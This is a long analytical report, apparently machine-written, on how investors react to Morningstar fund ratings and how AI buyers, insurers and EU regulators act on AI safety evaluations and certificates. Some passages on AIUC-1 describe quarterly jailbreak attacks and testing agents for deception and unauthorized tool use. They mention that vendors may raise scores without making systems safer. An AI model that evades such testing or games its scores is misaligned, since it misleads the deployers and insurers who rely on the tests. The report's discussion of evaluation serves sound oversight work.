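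Part of the stars' lead depends on which ratings the researchers counted as "buy". When they counted three or more stars, the score was 61.0%, not significantly better than that of the best alpha measure. Comparing equal numbers of funds is fairer. Among the top 7.4% of funds by each measure, five-star funds had inflows in 67.3% of months, against 61.7% for the funds with the best raw returns and 60.3% for those ranked highest on the simplest kind of alpha. In dollars, the stars had a large lead, at $37.3 million a month per fund against $18.8 million for raw returns. As a share of assets, though, the gap in flows between top and bottom funds was slightly larger for raw returns (2.85 percentage points a month) than for stars (2.68).

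So investors seem to follow both stars and raw returns, with little sign that they adjust for risk themselves. In the journal version of the paper, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) shift the emphasis to simple performance chasing as the best explanation of flows. Alpha Architect's summary, *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About*, still reports that stars and raw returns each have a strong effect of their own. But the 67.9% and the $656 billion come from the 2019 draft, which used older data, so they are best taken as figures for 1997 to 2011.

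The journal version also covers index funds, which copy a market index, so their high past returns reflect the market rather than a manager's skill. Investors chased returns among these funds about as strongly as among actively managed ones, according to Eller College of Management's *Why Do Mutual Fund Investors Do What They Do?* (2021).

### The June 2002 reform

In June 2002, Morningstar began rating funds within narrower style categories, so managers no longer earned stars because their style happened to do well. This works as a natural experiment because it changed what the stars meant without changing the funds. In the months before the reform, average ratings in the best- and worst-rated styles differed by up to two stars. Most of that difference then disappeared, and 54% of funds changed rating in June alone.

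Morningstar announced the change in February, four months before it took effect. An investor who understood the stars and wanted a good manager should have discounted the old ones and relied more on the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues found that the stars explained 4.2% of the variation in flows before the reform and 4.5% after it, beyond what past returns and style explained. Both numbers are small because monthly flows are very noisy, but investors clearly didn't start to follow the stars more closely once they became a fairer comparison of managers.

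A second test covered March, April and May of 2002. The ratings that funds were about to get in June were a good guide to how each compared with similar funds. If investors had been making that comparison themselves, their money should have followed the June ratings more closely than the current ones, but it followed the current ones instead. In other years, the same calculation came out positive about as often as negative.

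Ben-David and colleagues conclude that investors treat the stars as a trusted expert's recommendation and take little interest in how the expert reached it. This also counts against the rational model of stars, because a change in Morningstar's formula gives investors no good reason to change their beliefs about half the funds in the country.

Before Morningstar reformed its rating, the styles whose ratings had risen most took in about 15% more of their assets over the next year than those whose ratings had fallen most. Ben-David and colleagues found that this gap disappeared after the reform. Investors stopped crowding into recently successful styles because Morningstar had improved the rating, and they didn't need to understand how. If companies that buy AI models read safety scores in the same way, the people who design the headline score have a lot of influence over which models get used.

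### How flows helped past winners keep winning

Before 2002, funds' star ratings were partly self-fulfilling because investors' money followed them. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the feedback loop in *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*. When an investment style did well, its funds gained stars and investors sent them money. The managers bought more stocks of the same style, which pushed up prices and raised the funds' returns again. Funds in unsuccessful styles lost stars and money, and had to sell stocks.

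If this loop mattered, funds with high past returns should have stopped outperforming once the reform broke it. Ben-David and colleagues ranked US stock funds by their returns over the previous year. Before the reform, the top tenth went on to beat the bottom tenth by 2.86% a quarter, adjusted for market exposure, but after the reform there was no difference.

Investors who arrived after the earlier gains did worse. Before the reform, the funds with the largest inflows over three years went on to underperform those with the smallest by 1.61% a quarter. Ben-David and colleagues think this was partly because new money had pushed up prices that later fell back. This gap also disappeared after the reform.

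The evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole change to Morningstar's 2002 reform. Ben-David and colleagues used two comparison groups that the reform shouldn't have affected, and neither showed a statistically significant decline. But the estimated decline for stock funds outside the US was still 1.1 percentage points a quarter, and US funds that don't hold stocks had shown no persistence before 2002, so they had none to lose. The better evidence is that ratings, flows and returns changed right after the reform for the funds most exposed to it, which makes other explanations less likely.

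The study ranked funds by one-year returns, not by stars. But the old stars tracked past returns closely, so some of their predictive power in the 1990s probably came from investors treating them as forecasts and buying the highly rated funds. The stars could therefore have become worse forecasts overnight for reasons unrelated to the funds' managers. AI evaluations don't become more accurate in this way, because a company that adopts a model for its good safety results does not make the model safer.

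### Berk and Green's argument

In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed that inflows instead lower the returns of skilled managers. Suppose a manager can find enough good investments to earn $10 million a year more than the market, however much money the fund holds. With $200 million in the fund, this is 5% a year, or 4% after a 1% fee. Investors notice and add money until the fund holds $1 billion. The same $10 million is now 1% of assets, equal to the fee. The manager is as skilled as before and collects $10 million in fees instead of $2 million, but investors can now expect only the market's return.

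On this account, weak persistence is what we should expect if investors are good at spotting skill. Ben-David and his coauthors acknowledge that the theory is hard to refute in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. But they argue that it requires investors who can tell a skilled manager from one whose style or market happened to do well, and that investors who chase index-fund returns and followed the old star ratings so closely probably can't.

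Two well-known 2016 studies had suggested that investors can do this, at least roughly. One found that flows responded much less to the part of a fund's return that came from market movements than to its alpha. Ben-David and colleagues reproduced the result and found the response to market movements 72% smaller. They then generated artificial flows that responded equally to every kind of return and ran the same test on them. Even these flows appeared to respond less to market movements, by 64% in the more realistic version.

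The illusion arises because funds' market-related returns differ most in months when the market rises or falls sharply, and investors react less to performance in those months. When the test pools all months, the extreme ones dominate the estimate for market-related returns and make investors' response to those returns look weak.

This reply seriously weakens the idea that investors move their money to skilled managers. It does not show that a fund can grow without hurting its returns, and money invested for bad reasons could hurt a good strategy just as easily as money invested for good ones. Fees seem to me a bigger problem for Berk and Green.

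Low-cost funds beat high-cost ones in every period that Morningstar's Russel Kinnel tested. If investors moved money until every fund offered the same expected return, as in Berk and Green's model, expensive funds would end up smaller but would not do worse. Even where that model holds, a buyer gains nothing from a manager's skill, because other investors have already put in enough money to bring the fund's expected return down to that of other funds.

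### Flows after Medalist Rating changes

Morningstar's 2026 study of fund flows covers US rating changes from 2011 to 2025. It includes the forward-looking Medalist Rating, which for most of those years presumably means the older Analyst Rating. Actively managed funds that gained a medal grew by 39% from new money over the next two years, while those that lost one shrank by 14%. Index funds kept attracting money even after downgrades.

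Funds grew by around 40% after an upgrade in either their star rating or their Medalist rating. But two years after a Medalist downgrade, funds had shrunk by 12%, compared with 2% after the loss of a star. Morningstar suggests that investors see a lost star as a temporary setback and a Medalist downgrade as a judgment on the fund's long-term prospects.

That may be right, but this study compares funds with others in their category, which is a weaker method than Del Guercio and Tkac's. Analysts judge a fund partly on its people, so a respected manager's departure could cause both the downgrade and the withdrawals. Morningstar nevertheless describes rating changes as "catalysts that actively direct investor capital". It also recommends that fund managers license its ratings for their marketing, so it has a commercial reason to want the effect to look large.

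Other evidence suggests that the analysts have less influence. An earlier Morningstar study found that flows were less strongly linked to the Analyst Rating than to the stars. *What Should Investors Care About?* (Cheng, Lu and Zhang, 2021) reports that ordinary investors do not follow the analysts' recommendations at all, even though those recommendations identified funds that later outperformed.

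Ratings that don't measure returns can also move money. In 2016 Morningstar began awarding globes for the sustainability of a fund's holdings, and research cited in *Sustainability or Performance Ratings and Managerial Incentives* found that the globes significantly increased flows.

### How fund companies respond

With this much money at stake, fund companies have good reason to seek stars and advertise them. Research reviewed by Ben-David and colleagues finds that investors put more money into funds that advertise, and seem not to allow for companies advertising only their best performers. A company with 20 funds will usually have one with an excellent record, even if luck explains all the differences among them. One study found that fund advertisements in the most widely circulated US personal finance magazine never reported a fund's exposure to market risk.

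Companies can also change what a fund holds. Morningstar assigns a fund's style category based on the stocks it owns, so a fund that shifts its holdings enough can move into a category where its past returns look better against the competition. The reform that stopped managers from getting stars for a lucky style gave them this new reason to switch styles. IFA's *Beware Fund Companies Gaming Ratings System* explains that Cohen, Kim and So call such moves "box jumping", after the grid of nine boxes Morningstar uses to sort funds by style.

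Ben-David and colleagues say that complaints from fund managers were part of the reason for the reform. The managers objected that they got low ratings whenever their style did badly, however well they did against similar funds. They had a good point, and the change made the rating fairer, but the episode also shows that companies can influence how a rater grades them.

### Whether warnings help

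US rules require fund advertisements that show past returns to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested this warning in an experiment, *Worthless Warnings?*. The warning did not make people less willing to invest in the advertised fund or lower the returns they expected. A stronger warning, that high returns generally do not persist, was much more effective. It is less certain how far these results apply to decisions about real savings.

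The usual warning that past performance does not guarantee future results probably fails because few investors believe that it does. Their mistake is to treat past returns as a strong guide to future returns when they are a weak one, and the warning would be just as true if the correlation between the two were 0.9. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people either. Research quoted by Alpha Architect found that people with SAT scores above the 98th percentile still chased uninformative index-fund returns. A system card that only cautions that testing cannot guarantee safety has the same weakness, because readers still have to guess how much the tests can predict.

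## How companies and insurers act on AI safety evaluations

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answering questions. A company that wants one for its help desk can't watch it work for five years before choosing it, so the company has to rely on documents and whatever tests it can run itself. A start-up selling a support agent to a very large buyer faces custom evaluations, outside red-teams, legal reviews and security sign-offs, according to whyyoushouldjoin's *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. Smaller buyers presumably do less and rely more on tests that somebody else ran for another purpose.

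### From system card to contract

The buyer might start by reading the system card of the model behind the help-desk agent, or by checking the model's place on a leaderboard. Both describe past tests of the model. The agent also includes its own instructions, company documents, tools and permissions, and the model's developer has probably never seen it.

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response proposes telling banks that system cards and vendors' certificates may inform their checks but do not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

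If an AI agent gives a customer wrong information, the company that deployed it usually has to pay. *YOUR INSURANCE DOESN'T COVER YOUR AI AGENT*, by inesboutemadja, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a refund. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A good system card would not have changed the ruling. To pass the loss back to the vendor, a deployer needs a contract in which the vendor promises a level of performance or agrees to cover certain claims.

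### What AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for agents. External auditors whom AIUC has accredited check the vendor's controls, AIUC runs the technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. Under the July 2026 version, outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for

- harmful outputs, such as offensive content, deception and high-risk advice
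- answers outside its purpose, such as a shopping assistant giving medical advice
- invented facts
- unauthorized use of its tools
- any further risks that the vendor or its customers have defined.

The guidance also calls for quarterly test attacks on the agent, including jailbreaks. These are much closer to a help desk's real risks than 520 blunt harmful requests. Other parts of the standard are less demanding. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a vendor must "implement or document" safeguards. Monitoring the agent across risk categories once it is in use is optional, although people would need that monitoring to learn whether the tests had predicted its behavior.

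An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor needs quarterly tests to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or customers, among other things, but this advice doesn't set out which changes void a certificate. Under the standard, vendors document which changes need formal approval and test those changes internally. A vendor that switched models a week after a quarterly test could therefore run the new one for almost three months before an outsider tested it.

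ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers an organization's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Certification involves an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance, according to DQS, a certification body. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits that take a third as long as the first, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it over serious or uncorrected failures to meet the standard, as Sprinto's *Certification Frequency* explains. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out how certifiers should handle surveillance, special audits and withdrawal. A company could keep this certificate even if its agent gave bad answers, provided it had sound procedures for finding and correcting them.

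| Document | What it covers | Period | Who bears the loss if it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model version, as its developer tested it | Date of the tests | Usually the deployer |
| Leaderboard | Several models on the same inputs | Date of the run | Usually the deployer |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A named agent and its controls | 12 months, with tests every three | The deployer, unless a contract or policy covers it |
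| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organization's procedures for AI | Three years, with annual audits | The deployer, unless a contract or policy covers it |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | Its own term | Whoever the contract names |

Sellers claim more for the certificates than AIUC does. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page, says the certificate helps organizations show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification ordinarily means conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. Buyers should rely on AIUC's definition, which is about passing an assessment, rather than the sales page's claim about the future.

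### Conflicts of interest

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses its auditor and the agent it submits. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

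AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to want strict tests, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is an advantage over a rating agency, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC says that large established insurers back its policies, which cover up to $50 million. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to want strict tests. The founders' argument also doesn't apply to vendors who get certified without buying insurance, or to harm that never leads to a claim.

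Vendors that go through this process also tend to pass. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's team first works with the vendor to find gaps and address them before the final audit. Sensiba, another auditor, also describes fixing vulnerabilities before certification. These fixes are good for users, but the final results then describe a system that the vendor has just repaired with the tester's help, and other weaknesses may be as common as before.

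Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A public registry entry may not give these details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a company that sells AI sales coaching, describes AIUC-1 in general terms as verifying the security, safety and reliability of "a specific AI system or product", so the buyer still has to check that the audited product is the one on offer.

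### Whether safety scores change what companies buy

Researchers have measured how much money a fifth star brings to a fund, but their results don't show that safety evaluations affect AI purchases as strongly. Some people in the business think that evaluations matter a lot. In one article, whyyoushouldjoin argues that sales of cloud software sped up once vendors could show SOC 2 reports, which are auditors' reports on a company's security controls, and expects something similar for AI. Zeltser says only that requests from buyers would be the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified. Neither writer measured the effect on sales.

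The studies of fund flows worked because funds report their assets every month and because Morningstar sometimes changed a rating while the fund stayed the same. A comparable AI study would track a model's usage before and after someone published a safety result, with its price and abilities unchanged. This is difficult because developers tend to publish safety results on the day they release a new model, when price and abilities change too. Comparing vendors with and without certificates would not show whether certificates increase sales either. A vendor may get certified because a large customer has already promised to buy, and its sales would then rise even if the certificate persuaded no one.

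*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates how insurance affects AI adoption, with each company observing 12 others in its own sector and 4 in other sectors. Those numbers are assumptions, so the model can help explain how adoption might spread but can't show how many customers a better safety score would win. Until someone measures that, the fund-flow figures are a warning about how people can treat ratings, but not a basis for estimating the effect in AI.

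### How insurers price an AI system

Insurers have to turn their view of a system into a price. The starting point is

expected loss = expected number of claims × average cost of a claim

To estimate expected losses, an insurer needs an evaluation's harm rate, the number of conversations, the share of harmful answers that lead to claims, and the average cost of a claim. Suppose that a help desk handles 1.2 million conversations a year and that its AI agent gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000, or 1,200 a year. If one in 50,000 harmful answers leads to a claim, the insurer should expect 0.024 claims a year. At an average cost of $400,000 per claim, the expected loss is $9,600 a year.

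The insurer may know the harm rate more accurately than any other number in that calculation. If one harmful answer in 5,000 leads to a claim, the expected loss is $96,000, but safety benchmarks don't measure how often harmful answers lead to claims. That depends on how customers react, what courts decide and whether anyone notices the mistake.

The cost of a claim depends heavily on where the agent works. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent in financial services is riskier than the same system managing a shop's inventory, because its errors can lead to regulatory action and market losses. AIUC suggests tracking the largest transaction an agent can make, how fast it can transact, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. An insurer may learn more about cost from these figures than from any test of the model's answers. A $200 limit on refunds is also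 easy to verify and will probably still be in place next month. A fund's fees are similarly stable and easy to verify, and they predicted returns more dependably than star ratings did.

In the simulation of AI adoption, the insurer pays a fixed share of losses above a deductible, up to a limit. With an 80% share and a $100,000 deductible, a $500,000 loss would cost the insurer $320,000. Besides these payouts, the premium has to cover expenses, unusually bad years and the cost of holding capital against them. The simulation accounts for these with a multiplier of 2.95, which is a modeling choice and not a market price.

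### Credibility weighting

An insurer would rather price a client on its own claims than on a test, but most clients have too few claims for this. Actuaries combine the two with a credibility weight:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

estimated claim rate = Z × client's own rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Here n is the amount of experience with the client, and k measures how slowly that experience becomes informative. In the standard version, k is the variance that luck causes in one client's results divided by the variance in true claim rates among clients. k is large when claims are rare, because a short record then mostly reflects luck.

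For a client with 50 months of experience and a k of 1,000, Z is 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 0.05, so about 95% of the estimate comes from the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.2% a month, which matches the 0.024 claims a year in the example above, and a claim still costs $400,000.

| | Prior of 0.2% a month | Evaluation halves the prior to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No claims in 50 months | $9,143 a year | $4,571 a year |
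| One claim in 50 months | $13,714 a year | $9,143 a year |

More than four years without a claim lowers the expected loss of $9,600 by less than 5%. If the insurer halves its prior because of a good evaluation, the expected loss falls by half. A client with a good evaluation and one claim then has the same expected loss as a client with an ordinary evaluation and no claims.

Clients may well differ in risk in ways an evaluation could detect. If claims arrive at random, a k of 1,000 and an average monthly rate of 0.2% imply that clients' true monthly rates have a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so some clients are several times riskier than others. But the insurer can't use the formula to work out how much a good score should lower the prior. For now somebody has to choose that number by judgment, and it can matter more than the client's entire history.

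Fifty months is also longer than most AI agents have been in use. If the client has changed models several times in that period, even a Z of 0.05 may give its record too much weight.

### Products and exclusions in late 2026

AIUC's certificate is a condition of cover, or close to one, since Zeltser says certification enables the insurance. It also informs the underwriting, which whyyoushouldjoin describes as "tied to audit results". AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, covers data leaks and financial losses from invented facts, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The digest adds that AIUC modeled its standard partly on Moody's credit ratings, which fits a little awkwardly with Zeltser's comparison.

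Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Future Proof's *The Authority Stack*, a directory of AI insurance, describes Munich Re's aiSure product as parametric, meaning that an evaluation of performance during the policy determines whether the insurer pays. In a simple case, a vendor might guarantee that its fraud detector will be right 95% of the time, and the insurer would pay if later measurements showed 91%.

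Insuring an AI system's performance based on early tests is a better use of evaluation than treating the results as a certificate. The insurer loses money if the tests overestimate later performance, so it has a reason to check how well they predict it. But a system might meet its 95% target and still make one ruinous mistake, because measured performance doesn't always reflect actual harm.

Armilla is a specialist insurer that covers mistakes by AI agents. Phil Dawson, its head of AI policy and partnerships, said in an article from TPI Media Group that the whole intent of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". If so, an insurer can't assume that an employee will catch a bad answer before it does damage, and a test of the agent alone becomes more relevant to the price of a policy.

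Other insurers want less of this risk. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion normally applies whatever a client's test results were, so even a client with a good evaluation would have no cover for the excluded claims.

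Insurers are cautious partly because claims can be very large. S&P Global gives the example of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 with authors who had accused it of pirating about half a million books. Safety evaluations could not have forecast this loss, because it came from how the company had obtained books and not from its model's responses to users.

Cyber insurers have been less drastic. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing policy wording applies to AI. Clearer wording helps deployers, who otherwise may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim.

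### Correlated losses

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent, because a bad year for one client is usually an ordinary year for the others. AI may make losses less independent. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint report with Zurich Insurance Group in November on how seemingly separate AI systems can share underlying weaknesses.

The report describes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one failure hits them all. Correlation means different systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. For example, two shops might buy agents from unrelated vendors, and both agents might misread the same kind of refund request. Buying from several vendors protects a company against some outages, but much less against mistakes the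 vendors' systems share.

The effect on an insurer can be large even if every client's risk stays the same. If N clients each have a probability p of a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then

variance of total claims = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a given year, expects 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is 4.4, and a year with 40 claims would be extraordinary. If the correlation between clients is only 0.05, the standard deviation is 31.6. The average is still 20, but the insurer needs capital for years with 80 or 100 claims. Signing up more clients barely helps, because the standard deviation stays above one and a half times the average.

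Evaluating a single agent helps estimate its probability of failure (p), but not how strongly its failures correlate with those of other agents (ρ). Insurers could learn about ρ from benchmarks that run many models on the same prompts, as Naphade and colleagues did with 14 models, because testers can then check whether the models fail on the same ones. Insurers should consider that overlap as well as the average score.

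Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the Zurich and St. Gallen researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, and did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The research therefore does not provide a value for ρ. The report's main example is a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024 and had no direct connection to AI. The evidence shows that a large insurer takes the problem seriously and can explain how it would arise.

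The report also sorts risks by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover losses that are limited and understandable. Insurers have more trouble with known causes that can affect many companies at once, and with errors so obscure that nobody can tell who is liable. The most difficult losses to insure are systemic ones whose size and causes hardly anyone could predict. The researchers suggest that governments may have to share the cost of especially large systemic losses, as they do in some schemes for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

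Insurers already cover correlated losses from hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a failure in a widely used AI model would be different, because a hurricane is an outside event whose damage rises with measurable wind and water. It cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many clients at once.

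*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) lists standard mathematical tools, such as estimates of the worst plausible total loss and copulas, which describe how likely several bad outcomes are to occur together. It identifies calibration as the open problem. Insurers can include a correlation parameter ρ in their models but have little data for choosing its value.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that correlated AI losses are currently low or that insurers can manage them through exclusions, because most uses of AI are narrow and the market is young. It expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers and give AI more important work. That seems right, so a few years of low losses would be weak evidence of safety.

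### The case for pricing on evaluations before claims exist

Insurers have good reason to use evaluations even if nobody has proved that the scores predict claims. They need some initial estimate of each client's risk, and the alternatives are to charge every client the same or to offer no cover. A flat price attracts the riskiest clients, because it is a bargain for them, and drives away the safest. Even a rough evaluation could reduce this problem.

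An insurer can also make better use of a weak predictor than a deployer can. A five-star rating gave little assurance about any one fund, but an investor with a small stake in each of 1,000 five-star funds would get the average benefit fairly reliably. Likewise, an insurer with 1,000 independent clients can profit from a score that is wrong about many of them if it is right on average.

A large insurer could also discover its mistakes quite quickly. In the earlier example, 1,000 clients with a monthly claim rate of 0.2% would make about 24 claims a year, or about 12 if good evaluations really halved the rate. One year of claims would usually be enough to tell these apart, although it would take decades to learn much from any single client's record.

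The argument against using past evaluation scores to price insurance is that it assumes clients' risks are independent, claims arrive promptly, and the score keeps measuring the same thing. A weakness shared by many clients' systems might cause no claims for three years and hundreds in the fourth. Lawsuits can take years to arrive, so the first year's count may look low whatever the true rate. Once a good score lowers the premium, vendors have a reason to raise the score without making their systems safer.

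If an insurer uses the same evaluation for every client and the test misses a weakness they share, the insurer will set the price too low for all of them at once, and the errors won't average out. AIUC acknowledges a version of this risk, warning that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence".

Sorting clients by risk is also easier than setting the overall price level. An insurer might use an evaluation to correctly identify the safer half of its clients but underestimate everyone's claim rate by a factor of three. Its relative prices would be right, but it would still lose money on both halves.

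Insurers have a fairly strong case for using evaluations to adjust prices between clients, especially if they also check simple facts such as transaction limits. Until claims data exist, the case is weak for using evaluations to set the overall price level or to justify very large policy limits. An insurer can limit the damage from a wrong guess with low limits, short policies and varied tests. It can also record each client's evaluation results alongside its later claims. Within a few years, those records would show whether the scores predict claims well enough to be used in pricing, which deployers would also benefit from knowing.

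## How regulators turn evaluation results into permission to release

A regulator that misreads an evaluation may expose millions of people to a dangerous model or keep a useful one from them, while an insurer that makes the same mistake loses money and can raise its prices the next year. Even so, as of December 2026, few governments formally require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Most rules require developers to test their models, record the results and answer for them later.

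| Regime | What goes in | Legal effect | How long it lasts | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually the developer's own assessment | The system can go on sale | No fixed term, but outside certificates expire after four or five years | A substantial modification, or an authority's finding of risk |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer's evaluations and attack tests | Evidence of compliance, without approval | Until the next update of the developer's report | Serious incidents, changes to the model, a Commission inquiry |
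| US federal government | Up to 30 days of access before release | None on paper | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| California | A published summary of the developer's risk assessments | The developer has met its duty to disclose | Until the next new or substantially modified model | A new release |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute's own tests | None | No term | Nothing to reopen |

### High-risk systems in the EU

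The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants or pricing life insurance. A help-desk agent would usually not meet either condition.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the EU for merely postponing the requirements. Because of the delay, nobody will know for years how well the EU's assessments predict behavior.

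Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that developers do this assessment themselves for nearly all the listed uses. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. Developers of these systems may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority.

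Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants tests its own product, decides that it passes, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking that shows conformity with EU rules. The company chooses its own metrics and thresholds but must set them before testing. The European Commission can require outside assessment for more uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies (the organisations authorised to do outside assessments).

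Developers can also gain a presumption of conformity by meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's official journal. Authorities must then presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. If a standard required a harm rate below 1% on some set of prompts, a system that scored 0.9% would get the presumption even if nobody had checked whether the score predicts future behavior. That would matter a great deal, but the developer would have no legal reason to check it.

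So far, there are few harmonised standards that would let regulators presume an AI system complies with the EU's AI Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026. Like the ISO certificate that companies already buy, it covers an organization's procedures, not how its AI behaves.

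Under a narrower presumption, developers who train and test a system on data reflecting the setting where people will use it are presumed to have met the Act's requirement for representative data. This bears more directly on prediction because it rewards developers for making test inputs resemble real ones, but it covers only that one requirement.

### What reopens an EU assessment

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change that alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples and treats the modified system as a new AI system.

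The definition excludes changes that the developer specified in advance for a system that keeps learning, so a broad enough plan could cover a lot of new behavior. The developer is also usually the first to judge whether a change affects compliance, which may be hard to tell without repeating the tests. A shift in what users ask for doesn't count as a modification if the software stays the same, but it may make the old results poor forecasts.

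Post-market monitoring is meant to catch problems like this. Developers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. They must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. The template could usefully include a comparison of each system's test results with its later record, which the article on monitoring does not require.

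National authorities can order a developer to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. They can also act against a system that complies but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. When they report a failure, they may list a shortcoming in the harmonised standard as a cause. Under EU law, conformity is therefore not proof of safety, though a buyer who sees the CE marking may well assume it is.

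It is less clear whether authorities will use these powers. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission of any such model. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. This is one place where reassuring evidence about a model would have a direct legal effect.

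Developers of the remaining models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under its safety and security chapter, developers define tiers of risk in advance and decide whether a model stays within the acceptable ones. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a cycle of lighter evaluations during development, a full risk assessment just before release, and another before each update of the report on the model. For a developer's most capable models, these updates are normally due at least every six months.

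The code also requires a safety margin between the measured risk and the limit. Developers must allow for improvements in a model's abilities after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The last requirement is unusual because it makes predictive validity part of the decision. Its effect will depend on whether developers have a record of past accuracy.

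A developer may rely on the code to show compliance, but the Commission can still disagree, because following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research explains that only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

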